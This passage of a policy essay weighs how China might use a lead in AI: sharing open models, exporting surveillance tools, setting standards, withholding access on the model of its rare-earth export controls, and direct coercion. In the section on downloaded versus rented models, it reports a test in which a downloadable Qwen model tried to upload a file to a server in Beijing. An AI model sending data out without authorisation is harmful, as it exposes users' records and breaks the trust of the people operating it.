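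A sceptic can reply that a government can be brutal at home without threatening other countries. Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's use of AI. Repression at home is indeed a poor guide to conduct abroad. Britain and France were democracies when they ruled much of Africa, and plenty of dictators have left their neighbours alone. But China's treatment of other countries is better evidence of how it would use a lead in AI, and China already sells surveillance systems abroad and tells foreign airlines how to describe Taiwan.

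### From conduct to a prediction

Anyone who uses China's record to predict what it would do with an AI lead is relying on three premises:

1. What China funds, staffs, signs and enforces reveals what its leaders want.
2. They would still want the same things if fewer obstacles stood in their way.
3. An AI lead would remove some of those obstacles.

If all three hold, a China with a lead would do more of what it does now.

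A government's conduct is better evidence of its aims than its speeches are, because acting usually means giving something up. But conduct shows only what a government prefers among the options it has. China's failure to replace American aid in 2025, for example, is weak evidence about its aims because it lacked the staff to do so. Conduct abroad may also not reflect Beijing's preferences, since a Chinese company that sells cameras overseas may have no instructions from the government. The most useful evidence comes from decisions that the central government made itself, at some sacrifice, when it could have done otherwise.

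The second premise is weaker, because what governments want tends to change with what they can get. In 1823 the United States told European powers to stay out of the Americas, a defensive demand from a country with a small navy. By 1904 its navy was large, and Theodore Roosevelt claimed a right to police the governments of Latin America. Tobin found a milder change in China, whose leaders went from wanting to participate in reforming global governance to wanting to lead it. A Party that felt safe might instead demand less of foreigners. Xi is 73, so if China gained a lead in the 2030s, a different leader might decide how to use it.

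Whether a lead would remove obstacles depends on its size. The United States now leads by a few months, yet 37 governments, some of them close partners of Washington, joined China in WAICO. A decisive lead, by contrast, might let a country do years of research in months or break into its rivals' computers at will. Even a smaller lead could ease some constraints, particularly the shortage of skilled people that limits China's aid agency and police colleges. But it would not end China's need for export markets or let the country build an aircraft carrier quickly.

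The prediction is therefore most reliable for a short lead, when China's situation would still resemble today's, and much less reliable for the decisive lead that people like Amodei fear most.

### Why openness now proves little

The hardest objection is that we would expect any country that is behind in AI to act as China does now. Such a country gains from openness, because free models attract users who might otherwise pay the leader. It also gains from talk of sovereignty, because the leader can cut others off. Countries often change their principles when their position changes. The United States gave foreign authors no copyright before 1891, while its publishers earned part of their income from British books, and it championed copyright once it had its own books and films to sell.

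A government that wants dominance and one that only wants trade would both favour open models while behind in AI, so China's support for open models doesn't help us tell which kind of government it has. The same is true of its support for "digital sovereignty".

If Chinese companies release their models openly because they are behind, they would be expected to close them as they catch up. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and AI company, has provided a partial test of this. On 16 November 2026 it launched its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Customers have to pay for access.

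Alibaba had not caught up when it closed Qwen4-Max, although the decision looks like what the objection predicts. Qwen4-Max came first in only four of the 16 benchmarks for which Alibaba published results, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), from a Korean developers' forum. American models or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 were ahead in the rest. Alibaba had also already been keeping its top models closed since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba released in August 2026. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max.

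Alibaba's decision to keep its next flagship closed, while promising to release smaller models, has a simple commercial explanation. A company that gives its model away has to compete with everyone who offers the same model as a service. Alibaba had already tried to limit this competition with Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes a licence that requires a separate agreement from anyone who builds such a service on the model and earns more than $50 million a year from it. Keeping the next flagship closed protects sales more thoroughly than that licence does.

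Qwen4-Max therefore shows that Chinese companies' openness depends on their interests and can end without warning. It is poor evidence of how the government would use a lead in AI, because the government has given no public sign of being involved. An order from Beijing to keep the best weights in China would be much better evidence, especially if it came just as Chinese models took the lead.

The objection is weaker in fields where China already leads, such as refining rare earths and exporting facial recognition, because it has had the chance to use its lead there.

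### Five uses of a lead

Beijing could use an AI lead in at least five ways, and they require leads of very different sizes.

| Use | What it would look like | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing that builds dependence | Cheap or free systems that customers come to rely on | Small, or just a lower price |
| Tools of domestic control | Surveillance and censorship systems for other governments | None |
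| Setting standards | Technical rules written around Chinese products | Modest but lasting |
| Withholding access | Cutting off a country until it gives way | Large enough that no substitute will do |
| Direct coercion | Cyberattacks, or military threats backed by better AI | Probably decisive |

Chinese companies already release many open-weight models. *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (Oman Observer, 2026) explains these releases as a way to gain ground among developers around the world, and cites a research firm's August 2026 estimate that DeepSeek's V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper than Claude Fable 5. Developers could come to depend on Chinese models even if nobody planned it, because they build software around the model they know, and switching later takes time and money.

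The Chinese scholars Xu and Guo predicted that countries drawn in by economic gain would end up needing political ties with China. There is good evidence that economic gain draws countries in, but little that they come to need the political ties. Beijing has offered AI without asking for political alignment, and its tariff exemption for Africa required only agreement about Taiwan. If China had better AI to share, that is the condition it would be most likely to impose.

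### A downloaded model and a rented one

The power Beijing would gain from sharing AI depends heavily on how the customer gets the model. Suppose two governments want AI to answer citizens' letters about pensions. One downloads Qwen3.8-Max and runs it on computers in its own capital, while the other rents Qwen4-Max from Alibaba over the internet. If both then received Taiwan's president on an official visit and Beijing wanted to punish them, it would have to act through Alibaba, which could hardly refuse an order from the Party.

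| | Downloaded Qwen3.8-Max | Rented Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| The service now running | Beijing can't stop it | Alibaba could close the account within minutes |
| What the model answers | Stays the same unless the customer changes it | Alibaba could change it without notice |
| Running costs | The customer pays for electricity and hardware | Alibaba sets the price |
| Citizens' letters | Stay in the country if the computers are offline | Pass through Alibaba's systems |
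| Repairs and the next version | Alibaba could withhold them | Alibaba could withhold them |

The first government can be sure about the letters only if it keeps its computers offline. According to Stan, the AI company Cohere reported in October that another downloadable Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. One test isn't enough to establish why, but a ministry with pension records should take precautions before the reason is known.

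Renting is far cheaper, however, which gives a poor government a strong reason to choose the arrangement that Beijing can switch off. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million tokens (pieces of words) that it reads and $4.50 per million that it writes. If each letter takes 2,000 tokens to read and 500 to answer, a million letters cost $5,250. A government that ran Qwen3.8-Max itself would need specialized chips with 2.4 terabytes of memory to hold the model's 2.4 trillion parameters at one byte each, and those computers would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

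It could instead run a smaller model or pay another company to host the large one. But a foreign host could also cut it off, perhaps on orders from a different government.

For now, even the second government would lose fairly little. It could move its letters to an American service or a hosted copy of Kimi, and its pensioners would get answers again after a few weeks of disruption. The strength of the threat depends on how much better the Chinese system is than the best alternative, and on how hard it is to switch. With a three-month lead, the threat is weak. If Chinese systems could do work that no others could, and a country's hospitals and banks ran on them, its government would hesitate to invite anyone from Taipei.

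### Selling tools of domestic control

The best evidence on how China has used an existing lead in AI concerns facial recognition. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) studied surveillance deals from 2008 to 2021. They used the sources of a Carnegie Endowment report, searched the websites and press coverage of the companies it named, and added companies from a financial database. Software picked out possible deals, and a person checked each one. They found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

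The two countries' customers were different. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the 100 largest economies.

| Importing country | Deals with China | Deals with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Part of this difference could reflect wealth or distance, so Beraja and colleagues controlled for both and compared the sales with trade in other advanced technologies. By this measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such pattern, and neither did China's sales of the other technologies.

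The researchers also found that autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China in a year with unusually high unrest (one standard deviation more), with the exact figure depending on what else was controlled for. Purchases did not rise before the unrest. Mature democracies did not buy more in such years. Autocracies did not buy more from the United States, but they did buy more Chinese weapons.

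The result about unrest is suggestive but fragile. The lower estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the higher one barely is. The measure of unrest comes from news reports and counts investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

Countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest also tended to see their elections become less fair. Beraja and colleagues think it more likely that rulers who were tightening control both bought the cameras and made elections less fair than that the cameras caused the decline. The same decline appears, less clearly, among countries that bought from the United States. One of 21 non-democracies that bought more than the median amount from China during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that bought less. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

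The study is also limited evidence of Beijing's intentions. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy the surveillance technology, which counts against the idea that China rewards client states with it. But the researchers could not test whether the state secretly subsidized the exports. The companies had grown strong partly because Chinese police bought their products and gave them data to train on. The exports may therefore be a by-product of the Party's demand for surveillance at home, with companies selling their products to foreign rulers who had similar problems.

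The data end before the Global Security Initiative began and before chatbots became common. More recent evidence, such as the police ministry's exhibitions at Lianyungang, shows that the government promotes such sales, but not who bought the equipment or how they used it.

I expect a lead to change this use less than the others, because the necessary technology is already for sale. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. At Qwen4-Max's price, a model could read 1,000 words a day from each of those 16 million people for around $12 million a year. A government could do the same with a downloaded model, without asking Beijing. China could still make such systems better and easier to install, and nothing in its record suggests that it would refuse to sell them to a government because it jails journalists.

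### Writing the standards

China openly wants more influence over AI standards, partly through WAICO. A lead in AI would help even if China had no extra votes in standards bodies. Engineers in other countries would want their products to work with the best system available, so that system's design can become the standard before any committee meets.

So far there is more evidence that China wants to set international AI rules than that it has succeeded, and WAICO has yet to adopt a standard. China also has a reason to avoid writing rules that other countries dislike, because those countries could keep using American ones. That reason would weaken as the alternatives fell behind.

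A standard's effect on people would also depend on what it covers. A common file format mostly saves everyone money, but a standard that required every AI system to record each user's questions and let the police see them would build one government's approach to dissent into those systems.

### Withholding access

China's export controls on rare earths are the closest precedent for using an AI lead to pressure other countries. These metals go into the magnets used in electric motors and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. It introduced controls on some of the metals in April 2025 and greatly expanded the controls that October.

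With the October rules, Beijing claimed control for the first time over some foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). A German company might have needed Beijing's permission to sell a motor to South Korea. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that the rules covered many commercial goods, even those unrelated to national security. It also reported closer checks on goods meant for advanced chips or AI with possible military applications.

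Donald Trump responded immediately, announcing an extra 100% tariff on all Chinese goods on 10 October, according to the consultancy SFA Oxford. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October rules for a year. The United States in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items* interprets the exchange as a sign that Beijing will link export controls to trade talks.

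Beijing has kept this leverage. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Pitts (2026) points out that the controls of April 2025 stayed in force throughout the pause. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China also still bans exports to American military users of all "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

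This is strong evidence that China will withhold something others need when it is ahead, because the central government made the decision and accepted a real risk of losing sales. China also halted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, which suggests that it would do the same to smaller countries. If Beijing had a large lead in AI, it would probably keep its best systems from the American military, and it might well cut off a neighbour's access during a dispute over territory or weapons.

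The controls are weaker evidence that China wants a world in which others habitually defer to it. China copied the design of the October rules from American export controls, used them in a fight with the country that had restricted its access to chips, and traded them for relief from another restriction, as an ordinary great power would. The claim to license trade between other countries fits the order reading better, because that trade doesn't threaten the Party's hold on power. But Beijing paused the overseas rules before they were due to start on 1 December 2025, so nobody knows how it would have used them against countries with which it had no quarrel.

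AI would also be a different kind of chokepoint from rare earths. Customers can replace a chatbot within weeks if a similar one exists, whereas new mines and refineries take years to build. But an AI cutoff would be harder to evade, because nobody can stockpile a rented service, while traders can stockpile or smuggle metals. Beijing could also cut off one ministry without affecting a nearby hospital, and restore the ministry's access as soon as the minister apologized. AI would therefore be a more precise weapon than rare earths, but only while China kept its lead and its models stayed closed.

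### Direct coercion

China has used or threatened force mostly near home and over territory, as in its disputes with the Philippines and India. It has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, and it did not fight for Iran or Venezuela. If a lead in AI gave it better drones or the ability to disable an opponent's communications, this record suggests it would be most tempted to use them around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. Very little in the record suggests it would threaten distant countries such as Kenya or Peru.

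But China's record is also least informative here, because American forces and the risk of nuclear war have shaped all of it. Nobody knows how much of Beijing's restraint comes from fear rather than preference. An AI lead large enough to remove that fear would put China in a position it has never been in.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a partial comparison. The United States did not use its weapons to disarm the Soviet Union, though some prominent people urged it to threaten war. It had few bombs at first, its public was tired of war, and its leaders faced elections. A Chinese leader with a decisive AI lead would not face elections, and might believe that the lead was temporary and that Taiwan would never again be so easy to take.
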